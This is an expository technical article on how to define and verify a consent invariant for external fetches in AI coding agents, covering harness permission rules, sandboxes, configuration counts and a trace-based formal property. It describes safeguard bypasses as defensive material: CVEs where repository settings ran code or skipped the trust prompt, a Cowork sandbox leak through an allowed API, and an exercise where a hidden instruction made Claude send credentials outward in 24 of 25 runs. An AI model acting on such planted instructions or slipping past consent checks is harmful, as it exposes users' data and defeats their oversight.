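# Specifying and checking safety invariants across the configurations of an agent product

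## What an agent product is and what a safety invariant says

An agent product is a language model together with the software through which it acts for a user. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A programmer types a task, and the product reads files, edits them, runs commands and looks things up on the web until it has finished or needs help. Developers make promises about these products, such as that external fetches require consent. This means the product retrieves nothing from outside the user's machine unless someone entitled to approve that retrieval has done so and the approval is recorded. Such a promise is a safety invariant, a property that must hold at every step of every run. Although this one is simple to state, it is easy to break by accident because several parts of the product can fetch data, and most of them have settings.

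### One request through the product

Suppose a user asks for a library upgrade, and the release notes are on the web. The product sends the model the request, some project context and a list of available tools. The model returns text that includes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool on given inputs. Here the tool is a web fetcher and the input is an address. The call is only a proposal, so nothing has contacted the address yet. The software around the model, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the agentic harness, checks the call against its rules. If the call passes, the harness runs the tool and adds the page to the conversation. The model then reads the page and proposes the next step. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes this cycle as repeating until the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call.

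The loop needs very little code. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that one, Mini-SWE-Agent, uses about 100 lines and a single shell tool. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps. Codex, at the other end of the range, combines policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests and operating-system isolation on three platforms. Mini-SWE-Agent's reported results on a standard coding benchmark are still in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, so a good benchmark score is not evidence that a product has a consent check.

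In Claude Code the check starts with permission rules, which allow a matching tool call, deny it, or make the harness ask the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow rule gets no priority over a broad one, so if someone denies every web fetch and then allows one trusted domain, fetches from that domain are still denied.

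The model might propose a shell command that downloads the release notes, which a rule about the web-fetch tool would not cover. This is one reason for a sandbox, a boundary outside the model that limits which files and network addresses a process can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes Codex's sandbox mode, which determines what a command can technically do, from its approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. By default, commands that Codex runs on a user's machine have no network access.

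What happens next depends on the mode, a named setting that changes what the agent may do or when it must ask the user. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user decides whether a shell command runs. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283 onwards, whereas earlier versions did so only on certain plans. For customers on other plans who had kept the default, upgrading moved the decision from the user to the classifier.

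The agent may also ask a subagent, an agent that another agent starts for part of its task, to read the release notes. In Claude Code, the subagent works in its own conversation and returns a summary, so the parent's conversation may not show which pages the subagent fetched. Users can also add components. A plugin is an added component that extends the product; *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) describes Claude Code plugins that bundle skills (instructions the model loads when it needs them), subagents and hooks. A hook is a shell command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as after every file edit, regardless of what the model chooses. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and one of those tools may well fetch web pages but have a name that no existing rule mentions.

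A configuration is one complete choice of settings, mode, platform, plugins and version. Five modes, three operating systems, a sandbox switch and ten optional plugins already give 5 × 3 × 2 × 2¹⁰ = 30,720 configurations of a single version. The choices also interact, so the same line in a settings file can be binding on one machine and not on another. Claude Code, for example, accepts extensions called mods, which can answer permission questions. On a machine with administrator-managed settings, or under a Team or Enterprise login, a deny rule by default still blocks a call that a mod approves. Anthropic states that without either, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

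Whether the product kept its promise in a given run depends on the trace, the ordered record of events such as tool calls, approvals and results. Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents separates the trace from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. The outcome can't be used to check consent, since an upgraded library looks the same whether or not anyone approved the fetch. Many traces are also inadequate for this check. The UK's AI Security Institute says a transcript typically includes the task, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs, but doesn't list approvals. Codex can export an event for each tool decision, with the verdict and whether the user or the configuration supplied it, but OpenAI leaves this export off by default.

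### What an invariant claims

Here are two simplified traces, in which *u* is a web address:

- propose(*u*), ask(*u*), approve(*u*), fetch(*u*), result(*u*)
- propose(*u*), fetch(*u*), result(*u*)

The trace without an approval violates the invariant at the fetch, unless an earlier approval already covered *u*. One violation refutes the invariant, however many other runs satisfy it.

Most measurements of agents tolerate occasional failures. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers to follow aggregate pass rates over time rather than block a code change because of one evaluation run, since models are nondeterministic and single runs are noisy. This is sensible advice for measuring the quality of a model's work, but applying it to consent would be a mistake, because even a 99.9% pass rate proves that the invariant is false.

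Clean runs are only limited evidence that an invariant holds. If a team records 3,000 independent runs without a breach, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a breach rate of about 0.1%, because (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. At a million runs a day, that is up to a thousand unapproved fetches daily. This holds only if the tested runs resemble real use, including the configurations people have.

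Another way to support a claim about all runs depends on the kind of property being claimed. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a run that stops repeats its last state forever, and a property as the set of runs that have it.

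- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that lies in *P*.

"No external fetch happens without prior consent" is a safety property because any violation occurs at an identifiable step, and later approval does not undo the fetch. "Every approved fetch eventually runs" is a liveness property because, however long the user has waited, the fetch might still run. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, because "every approved fetch runs within a minute" is violated once a minute passes without the fetch running. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed requirement can always be split into the two.

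Safety and liveness need different arguments. To prove a safety property, one shows that it holds at the start and that no possible step can break it. The property then holds in every run, including runs nobody has executed. Proving liveness requires showing that the product keeps getting closer to the good event.

However, a system that does nothing satisfies all its safety properties, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. For example, a product that never fetches anything keeps the promise not to fetch without consent. The promise therefore needs a companion requirement that approved fetches still work, because otherwise the easiest way to fix any defect is to switch the feature off.

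### What the model tends to do and what the software allows

A developer can write "always ask before fetching from the web" into the model's instructions. Good models will mostly comply, and the instruction is worth having because it spares users pointless prompts and refusals. But it only affects what the model tends to propose. In Claude Code, the permission rules are in the harness, and Anthropic states that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

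Safety guarantees can only come from the harness. Nobody can list everything a model might output, its output can change because of a sentence on a web page it just read, and a new version behaves differently. The check in the harness is ordinary code with a limited number of paths, so a developer can assume the worst case, that the model may propose any tool call at any moment, and work out whether an unapproved fetch can still get through. If it can't, the result holds even if the model is careless, manipulated or replaced by a newer version.

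The theory behind this is older than language models. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it just before a violation. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Consent before fetching qualifies, and so does access control generally. A promise that no private data influences what the agent sends out does not, because one cannot judge it from a single run: it depends on what the agent would have sent had the data been different. (A monitor can still enforce something stricter, such as no sending at all after reading a private file.)

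Even if a property is a safety property, a monitor may be unable to enforce it. The monitor must be able to observe and stop every relevant step, and the program it watches must not be able to tamper with it. A monitor cannot enforce the one-minute deadline, because it can halt the product but cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later added this limit to the theory by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In an agent product, for example, the harness can refuse to call an MCP server on another company's machine, but once it has made the call, it cannot control what that server fetches.

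Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target." The warning applies almost unchanged to fetches.

Some products let a model make the permission decision, so permission itself depends on a model's tendencies. Claude Code's auto mode does this, as does Codex when a reviewer agent handles approvals. The software can then guarantee that no reviewed action runs without the reviewer's approval, but it can't guarantee that the reviewer is right, so the reviewer's errors have to be measured as a rate.

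Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight harnesses over one quarter of 2026 and found that behavioural policy was moving from prompt text into software configuration. This shift helps anyone who wants guarantees, but it also adds settings that can be misconfigured.

### What bug reports show

The best count so far of how often these products fail because of their software, and how often because of the model, comes from *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 6,051 bug reports that the Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI projects had closed on GitHub by 12 December 2025. They removed duplicates, obsolete and test issues, and reports caused by a user's own misuse or configuration error by hand, which left 3,864 bugs. Agreement between the people doing the sorting was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance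 and reaches 1 at perfect agreement, was 0.82). Three of the researchers then built categories from 600 of the issues and labelled the rest by type, root cause, symptom and location.

| Category | Labelled by | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and setup | root cause | 613 | 15.9% |
| Model logic and behaviour | root cause | 385 | 10.0% |
| Permissions and security | root cause | 160 | 4.1% |
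| Security and data management | symptom | 128 | 3.3% |
| Security | type | 66 | 1.7% |

Configuration and setup was the second most common root cause (15.9%), after errors in connecting to outside services and programming interfaces (21.4%). So most of the problems were in the part of the product that developers can inspect and test. The 15.9% is a share of all bugs, not of *safety* failures. The category includes many bad paths, missing environment variables and failed installations, and two thirds of all the bugs were plain malfunctions.

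Of the 160 bugs under permissions and security, 85 were operations that failed because the product had too few privileges, which is roughly the opposite of a broken consent promise. The closest match to such a broken promise is among the symptoms, where 41 reports, about 1% of the total, describe actions that happened silently or without authorisation.

That 1% cannot be used to estimate how often consent fails, because nobody knows how many runs lie behind the reports. People report what gets in their way, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this lowers the model's share, since users tend to tolerate or correct a poor answer. The bias must be far worse for consent, because a fetch that skips the prompt interrupts nobody and lets the task finish a little faster. Rare configurations also have few users to notice failures, and researchers often report serious vulnerabilities privately. The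 team did not reproduce the bugs, so each root cause is an interpretation based on a careful reading of the report.

Inspecting configurations directly can reveal problems before anyone complains. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned public GitHub repositories that contain settings for coding agents. Of 2,660 assembled setups, 409 (15.4%) had at least one exposure or conformance problem. Among the setups that declared MCP servers, 24.5% had a declaration with no fixed version, so the code behind the tool can change while the repository stays the same. The team examined what the files declare and did not measure what happens when an agent runs with them. Their scanner also misjudged a documented exception in the permission rules, and the automated audit meant to catch such mistakes made the same mistake.

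## Listing every route to an external fetch and every setting that affects it

A scanner for settings files, such as the one Kapner and colleagues built, finds problems only in settings its developers knew about. A safer way to check a consent promise is to start from the effect, here an external fetch, and list every route through the product that can lead to it. Several routes involve no tool call, so the product's tool list is an incomplete inventory of them.

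### The routes and the settings that govern them

For each route, the inventory should record which process makes the request, what triggers it, which setting can stop it and whether anyone sees a prompt first. The table outlines this for Codex and Claude Code, based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, *Permissions* and *示例配置* (the Chinese edition of its sample configuration file), and Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

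| Route | Setting that governs it | What no setting in that column covers |
|---|---|---|
| Search or fetch tool | Codex: `web_search`. Claude Code: `WebFetch` rules | Fetches by any other route |
| Shell command | Codex: sandbox mode, command network switch, proxy rules. Claude Code: `Bash` rules, sandbox domain lists | Commands that someone has approved to run outside the sandbox |
| Package installer | The same as for the shell command that starts it | Codex cloud's set-up phase, which can use the network before the agent starts |
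| MCP server | Codex: tool lists and approvals for each server. Claude Code: `mcp__` rules | Whatever a remote server fetches once the harness has called it |
| Hook | Codex: `hooks` switch. Claude Code: `allowManagedHooksOnly` | The addresses a permitted hook contacts |
| Browser | Codex: website approvals in its Chrome extension | Content an approved page loads from other sites, until a test shows otherwise |
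| Image in rendered output | None that either company's permission rules name | The whole route |
| Startup | The trust prompt; in Codex also `check_for_update_on_startup` | Anything that happens before the prompt |

The top two rows belong together because a rule about Claude Code's web-fetch tool doesn't stop shell commands from fetching. Rules that restrict a download program's arguments are fragile, since the same request can be written in many ways. Anthropic suggests denying such programs and sending permitted fetches through the web-fetch tool. Codex also controls the two routes separately, so its web search can be live while its shell commands have no network access.

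MCP servers are less restricted than you would expect from the permission rules. Claude Code's rules can block a call to a server, but its sandbox restricts only shell commands and the processes they start, so it doesn't cover a server that the harness launched itself. Codex's permission profiles, which are named sets of file and network rules, likewise apply only to sandboxed local commands. MCP servers, app connectors and browsers have separate controls, such as the website approvals that OpenAI documents for Codex's Chrome extension.

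Images are the easiest route to forget. If the interface displays the model's answer as formatted text and the answer contains a link to an image, the interface can fetch the image automatically. The model hasn't called a tool, so there is no call for a permission rule to match. A terminal that prints plain text doesn't fetch the image, which is one reason to count the surface (terminal, editor or desktop app) as part of the configuration.

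An allowed address can also lead to others. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Its sandbox was supposed to let the user's files go only to approved destinations. This failed in the normal configuration because the allowed domains had to include Anthropic's own API, which also accepts uploads to other customers' accounts. Anthropic added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token and blocks headers that would make the server fetch something on the caller's behalf. Anthropic now considers an allowed domain to be a grant of every function reachable through it. For the inventory, this means checking whether any allowed service will fetch pages for its callers.

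### Code that ran before the trust prompt

When a programmer opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Nothing in the folder should take effect until they answer, because they haven't yet consented. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before that point. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup. Project settings can define hooks, so a stranger's hook in the repository could run before the prompt appeared. In the other two cases, Claude Code also parsed input from the folder before establishing trust.

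Anthropic fixed each case the same way, by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before parsing or executing project configuration. Deferring execution alone would be weaker, because a value that Claude Code has only read can still change what its own code does next. *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an example. Before version 2.0.65, Claude Code could take the address of its model service from the repository's settings and send requests there before showing the prompt, possibly exposing the user's access key. This was an external request without consent, and the repository didn't need to run any code of its own to cause it.

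Some of these failures depended on things that don't appear in any settings file. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), a record in the public register of vulnerabilities, versions before 1.0.39 could run project code through Yarn plugins before the user accepted the prompt. This happened only on machines with version 3.0 or later of Yarn, a package manager, so a tester with an older version would have missed it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), a separate bug in the prompt's implementation also let project code run early in versions before 1.0.111.

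Deferral doesn't help if the repository can influence whether the prompt appears. MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) covers versions before 2.1.53, which determined the permission mode from settings files, including the repository's, before checking whether to show the prompt. A repository could therefore select a mode in which Claude Code skipped the prompt. Anthropic fixed that, but versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 had a different defect with the same result. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), the trust check relied on a file from the repository without validating its contents. Anthropic fixed this in 2.1.84. Because the problem came back after a fix, the startup row needs checking again at every release.

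A well-timed prompt can also fail to get consent. GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) describes a prompt that asked whether the user trusted the files in the folder but didn't make clear that answering yes let Claude Code execute them without further confirmation. Anthropic rewrote the warning.

Codex similarly loads project configuration only once the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Unattended runs are harder because nobody can answer a prompt. The release notes collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) list a bug fix for `codex exec`, the command for such runs, in version 0.169.0 from 13 November 2026. The command now keeps project configuration and MCP servers off in untrusted directories, even when the run asks for write access to the workspace. Whoever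 starts the run can record trust explicitly with a flag. The fix suggests that earlier versions did not always follow the trust rule.

### Counting the configurations

Once the routes are on paper, the settings that affect them can go next to them. Here is a first attempt for Codex, with the sandbox modes, approval policies and reviewers from OpenAI's *Sandbox*:

| Choice | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
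| Sandbox mode | read-only, workspace-write, full access | 3 |
| Approval policy | untrusted, on-request, never | 3 |
| Reviewer of approval requests | user, reviewer agent | 2 |
| Web search | disabled, cached, live | 3 |
| Operating system | macOS, Linux, Windows | 3 |
| Surface | desktop app, editor extension, command line | 3 |
| Who makes the request | main agent, subagent | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 972 combinations. When the approval policy is "never", Codex never asks for approval, so the reviewer setting has no effect. That reduces the six pairs of policy and reviewer to five, and the total to 810. Ten optional plugins, each on or off, multiply the total by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which gives 829,440 combinations.

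This count is already out of date because OpenAI's sample configuration has a fourth web-search value, `indexed`. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) dates this value to Codex 0.142 in June 2026. The cached setting fetches no pages and returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. With `indexed`, the search is live, but Codex can open only pages that OpenAI's server approves. The fourth value raises 972 to 1,296 and 810 to 1,080, and the plugins raise 1,080 to 1,105,920.

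More seriously, the table leaves out network access, the setting that matters most for shell fetches. In workspace-write mode, a separate switch gives commands network access, and an optional proxy can then limit the destinations. OpenAI says the proxy does nothing while the network is off, so the two switches produce three behaviours: no network, filtered network and unrestricted network. Counting these separately increases the sandbox states from three to five and the configurations from 1,080 to 1,800.

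The approval policy has grown too. A fourth option, `granular`, lets the user keep some categories of prompt and reject others automatically. There are five categories and so 32 variants, one of which rejects everything and needs no reviewer. Policy and reviewer then form 68 pairs instead of five:

5 × 68 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 24,480

With the ten plugins, that comes to about 25 million combinations. The true number is higher, because this count treats native Windows and Linux-on-Windows as one system, though Codex sandboxes them differently, and ignores which domains the proxy allows. No team will run every combination for each release, so teams have to sample, and they need the list of routes and settings to know what the sample left out.

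Dropping equivalent configurations is sensible, but it assumes that the code behaves as documented. If a bug made the reviewer setting have an effect under "never", a test plan based on the smaller count would miss it. Testing a few of the dropped combinations takes little effort and could catch such bugs.

### Settings from several layers

A user rarely chooses all these values in one place. Claude Code takes settings from five layers. From strongest to weakest, they are administrator-managed settings, command-line arguments, the user's local settings for the project, settings shared through the project's repository, and the user's general settings. For permission rules, however, a deny in any layer overrides an allow in any other. If a user's general settings deny a domain, it stays blocked even if the project's shared settings, which normally rank higher, allow it. An administrator can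 also make Claude Code ignore every permission rule outside the managed settings.

Behaviour is hard to predict from any one file. Suppose a user writes a rule that Claude Code must ask before every shell command, then turns on the sandbox. By default, sandboxed commands will run without a prompt, because the sandbox takes its place. The ask rule is still in the file, so an auditor who reads only that file will conclude that the user approves each command.

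In Codex, an unset `web_search` defaults to cached but becomes live when the user selects full access, so "unset" is a separate value to test. OpenAI warns that permission profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains an old `sandbox_mode` line, that line normally displaces the newer profile, including any domain list in it.

The record should therefore give each setting's effective value, which is the one the product acts on after combining all the layers, and the layer it came from. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists each permission rule with the file that supplied it. The record should also cover what the platform actually enforces. For example, Codex has two versions of its sandbox on native Windows, and OpenAI describes the network isolation of the `unelevated` one as weaker. If the user changes mode during a session,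 the record should include the change, or the later steps will appear under the wrong configuration.

Administrators can reduce the number of configurations to check by forbidding some of them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own set-up, which permits only the read-only and workspace-write sandbox modes, restricts web fetches to OpenAI's cache and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Removing full access and every search mode except cached would cut the 1,800 configurations above to 360. This is often a better use of time than writing more tests, provided tests confirm that users cannot bypass the restriction.

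### What inventories miss

Documentation often leaves defaults unclear. In OpenAI's sample configuration, the entry for analytics says only that Codex uses its default behaviour when the user sets nothing, which leaves open whether the product contacts a server. OpenAI's documents also describe the sandbox default differently. The sample configuration gives it as read-only, the sandbox guide calls workspace-write the default for local work, and the security guide explains that Codex recommends one or the other depending on whether the folder is under version control. Each may be right in its context, but a tester who copies the default from one of them could test a configuration that few users have.

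Experimental flags are harder to track because they can add a route or disable a control. The sample configuration notes that domain rules in a Codex permission profile apply only when the `network_proxy` feature is on, and the security guide lists that feature as off by default. Someone could list allowed domains, turn on network access and still get no filtering. Codex also gains new flags quickly. In the releases that Releasebot collected for early November 2026, version 0.167.0 added an experimental option to use the operating system's proxy settings, and 0.169.0 extended an opt-in connection to Codex's cloud service. Vaughan describes another flag that lets the agent run web searches from within code it writes. The inventory should include each of these, even if it is off by default.

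Some settings are controlled from outside the user's machine. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that limits ChatGPT's web search to indexed and cached pages. Some regulated workspaces have it by default, and others may need OpenAI to configure it, so two people with identical local settings can get different behaviour. Claude Code can also receive managed settings from a server. An administrator can require it to fetch the latest settings before starting and to exit if the fetch fails. This is worth doing because a test may otherwise run under outdated settings. The startup request is also an external fetch, so it needs its own entry in the list.

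Documentation won't cover every route and setting, so a tester also needs to compare the inventory with what the product does. The tester can run the product on a machine that logs every outbound connection, open both trusted and untrusted folders, use each feature at least once, and investigate any connection that doesn't match a row in the inventory. This catches only requests that start on the machine. When a remote MCP server or a provider's search service fetches a page, the log shows only traffic to that service, and the tester must rely on the operator's records or promises about what happened next.

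## Turning "external fetches require consent" into a precise property

A developer has to define "external", "fetch" and "consent" before anyone can write a test, because each term has several reasonable meanings. A log of outbound connections shows which requests left the machine, but which of them violated the requirement depends on the definitions, so the same log can pass under one set and fail under another.

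### What counts as external

So far, "external" has meant outside the user's machine. Under that definition, almost every run is a violation, because the harness sends the conversation to a model provider at each step. Exempting the model service fixes this, but the exemption should be limited to a fixed address, or one that only the user or an administrator can set. If it covered whatever address the settings contain, the property would not have caught the Claude Code defect that let a repository supply that address.

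Requests to localhost, the machine's own address, stay on the machine, but the program that answers them may fetch data from the web. Exempting localhost from the consent requirement is reasonable only if the inventory has a separate row for what those programs fetch.

Servers on a company network are outside the employee's laptop and often hold more sensitive material than public websites do, even though the network feels internal to the employee. Counting these servers as external and letting an administrator give standing consent for named hosts is simpler than defining "the company network", since a definition would have to account for employees taking their laptops home.

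A vendor's cache is the hardest case. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who need extra protection, limits browsing to cached pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, no live request leaves the network that OpenAI controls. The website's owner therefore learns nothing, though OpenAI still receives the query. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, adds that cached pages can still contain malicious instructions that affect the answer. Cached reads can therefore be exempt from the consent requirement if the promise covers only disclosure to third parties, but not if it also covers what the agent reads.

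### What counts as a fetch

A fetch can upload data as well as read it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a page sends the website the full address, which websites commonly log. That address can contain text from earlier in the conversation. The definition should therefore cover every outgoing request, including those made by tools labeled read-only.

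Before sending a request to a site, the machine looks up the site's numeric address through a name server. This query discloses the hostname even if the harness then blocks the connection. A strict definition counts the lookup as a fetch, so the harness must get consent first, while a looser definition allows the lookup without consent. Either is defensible, but the developer should write down which one applies, because networking libraries often look up names automatically.

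A site can also redirect the client, which means telling it to request a different address. Stan Ventures' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Link Access After Data Leak Risk* reports that redirects were one reason OpenAI didn't rely on a list of trusted sites, because a request to a trusted domain can end up elsewhere. OpenAI instead lets agents load an address automatically only if an independent index has already recorded that exact address on the public web. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything private from it.

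### Who consents, and to what

Consent has to come from a person entitled to give it, usually the user or an administrator. A web page, a repository or the model itself cannot give consent. If a reviewer agent is allowed to approve requests, the trace should record its approvals as delegated, so that nobody later mistakes them for the user's.

The user's own task text is a less obvious problem. If someone types an address into a prompt, it seems pedantic to ask whether the agent may visit it. In February 2026, however, a researcher at Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which an employee launched Claude Code with a prompt that someone else had written. The prompt looked like routine work but included an instruction to send credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 attempts. If everything in a prompt counts as consent, all 24 runs kept the promise. Requiring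 a separate approval that shows the destination and the data would at least make these runs distinguishable from ordinary ones. (Whether people read such approvals is a question for measurement.)

The data sent in a fetch matters because a user who agrees to let an agent read a site's documentation hasn't agreed to send the site part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a mechanism called Safe Url, which tries to detect when a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party. When it detects this, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

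Approvals also need an expiry condition. An approval could end after a single request, at the end of a session or when someone revokes it. Long approvals are riskier for remote tools because, as Anthropic points out, the operator of a hosted MCP server can change what the server does at any time after the user has approved it.

### The property over traces

With these choices made, the promise needs only three kinds of event:

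- grant(*g*, *p*, *S*, *T*): person *p* gives approval *g*, which covers the destinations in the set *S* until time *T*
- revoke(*g*): someone entitled to do so withdraws approval *g*
- fetch(*d*): a request to destination *d* starts

A trace e₁, e₂, …, eₙ satisfies the property if, for every eᵢ = fetch(*d*) with *d* external, there is an earlier event eⱼ (*j* < *i*) such that:

- eⱼ = grant(*g*, *p*, *S*, *T*), where *p* is entitled to consent and *d* is in *S*
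- eᵢ happens no later than *T*
- no event between eⱼ and eᵢ is revoke(*g*)

Suppose the user approves docs.example at 10:00, until 11:00, so the product can read release notes. Each of these traces begins with that grant.

| Trace | Later events | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10:05 fetch(docs.example) | Passes |
| B | 10:20 revoke(*g*); 10:25 fetch(docs.example) | Fails at the fetch |
| C | 10:05 fetch(docs.example); the site redirects to files.example; the tool requests files.example | Depends on the definition of a fetch |

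Trace C passes if a fetch means one call to the web-fetch tool, since its only call is to an approved destination. It fails if a fetch means one network request, because it includes a second request, to files.example, which no grant covers. The network definition suits this promise better because files.example receives a request that the user never approved. This definition leads to some extra prompts, which the developer can reduce by listing a site's usual redirect targets in the original approval. It also requires a more detailed trace, because traces A and C look identical in a log that records only tool calls.

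The formula resembles a rule in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks an agent's plans and tool calls against formal rules. The rule, written for an airline agent, requires every cancellation to follow an earlier call confirming, for the same reservation, that the passenger hasn't flown yet. It has no time limit, so a single check permits a cancellation at any later point in the trace. A consent rule of the same form would make every approval permanent. A one-time approval needs an added condition that no earlier fetch has used *g*, which is much easier to check if each fetch event records the approval it relied on.

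### When the destination is right and the request is wrong

The property above would still have missed the Claude Cowork failure, in which files could reach another customer's account through Anthropic's own approved API. The trace of such a run contains a grant covering Anthropic's API and then a request to that API, so it passes. The proxy that checked outgoing traffic also applied its rule correctly. The fault was in the rule, because asking the model a question and uploading a file to a stranger's account both send requests to the same destination.

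To fix the property, we replace the destination *d* with a whole request (destination, operation, account and data) and let *S* be a set of such requests. An approval can then cover calls to the model from this session's account without covering uploads to any other account.

Anthropic's fix follows the same idea. The proxy now passes only requests that carry the session's own token, and it blocks headers that would make the server fetch something for the caller. Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs code because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. The token only identifies the account a request belongs to, so someone still has to list which operations the token allows.

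Few developers can list every function of every website, so for an unfamiliar site, the approval has to limit what data the agent can send. For example, an approval to read a public page could exclude file uploads and any URL that contains text from the user's files.

### Why "private data never leaks" is a different kind of property

Even a detailed consent rule can't express the promise that private data never leaks. Suppose the user has approved two public pages, one about asthma and one about diabetes. The agent reads the user's medical file and fetches the diabetes page. Consent covers the request, and the address contains nothing from the file, but the website may still learn the diagnosis.

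The leak shows only when one compares this run with another in which the file was different, so the promise is a claim about pairs of runs:

For any two runs that differ only in the private data, an outside observer sees the same requests.

A violation consists of two traces, each of which may look harmless. Computer scientists call this requirement noninterference, and call properties that compare runs hyperproperties. Language models make noninterference harder to test because they can produce different requests from identical inputs. A tester has to run the agent many times with each version of the file and compare how often each request appears, which gives statistical evidence but no guarantee.

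Developers therefore usually enforce a stricter or rougher rule that can be checked on one trace, such as tracking where data came from. SOTERIA records which tools' outputs contributed to each value in a plan. An address built from the text of a file inherits the file's origin. But if the plan reads the file and then chooses between two fixed addresses, as in the medical example, the chosen address has no recorded origin, because assigning a constant clears the record. He and colleagues use the tracking for another purpose, such as making sure a refund amount comes from a real reservation, where this gap does less harm than it would if the tracking were used to stop leaks.

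### Deriving the requirements from hazards

The definitions so far came from thinking of awkward cases, and someone else might think of different ones. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic start. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields that looks for accidents caused by interactions between parts that each work as designed. The Cowork failure fits that description well.

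The analysis begins with the people affected, including those who never use the product. For each of them, the developer lists what they value and restates each value as a possible loss. The developer then identifies the behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and writes requirements to prevent them. Finally, the developer turns the requirements into rules that software can check.

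The paper's example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the colleagues why. The user values privacy, so the loss is the disclosure of the appointment, and the requirement is that notifications contain only essential details unless the user authorises more. This becomes a checkable rule: only attendees may see an event's details, anything derived from those details is at least as restricted, and no email may contain data its recipient may not see. The colleagues value timely notice, so a second rule, about the order of actions, requires that emails to all attendees directly follow each change.

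Even this careful example doesn't fully define "directly". With three attendees, only one email can come directly after the change, so the word must mean something looser than it appears to.

Applied to external fetches, the method might produce this:

| Loss | Behaviour that could cause it | Consequence for the property |
|---|---|---|
| A third party receives private data | A request contains text from the user's files | Grants must cover data as well as destinations |
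| An outsider's text steers the agent | The agent reads a page nobody approved | Cached pages count as fetches |
| Someone changes an internal system by accident | The agent sends a request to a company server | Company hosts count as external |
| The user can't finish the task | The harness blocks an approved fetch | A companion requirement must protect approved fetches |

Whether the property covers pages in the vendor's cache depends on which losses in the table the developer has decided to prevent. If the second loss is one of them, cached pages are in scope.

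Doshi and colleagues also modelled their calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible trace up to a chosen length. It quickly found traces that leaked private data, but found none once the rules were added. Useful traces, such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying people, remained possible. The result depends on accurate labels for what each tool can do and which data is private. The Model Context Protocol makes such labels optional, and the researchers want them to be mandatory. They also limit their method to agents built for one task, since it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that does everything. Coding agents are closer to the general kind. One narrow promise about fetches is still manageable for them, but a complete hazard analysis would be a far larger job.

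### Tool contracts

A rule over traces assumes that each tool does what its trace entry suggests. A tool contract makes this assumption explicit by stating a precondition that the inputs must meet before the tool runs and a postcondition that the result must meet. In SOTERIA, a payment tool's precondition might be that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and its postcondition that the tool returns a confirmation number. Contracts apply to one call at a time, while separate policy rules cover sequences of calls.

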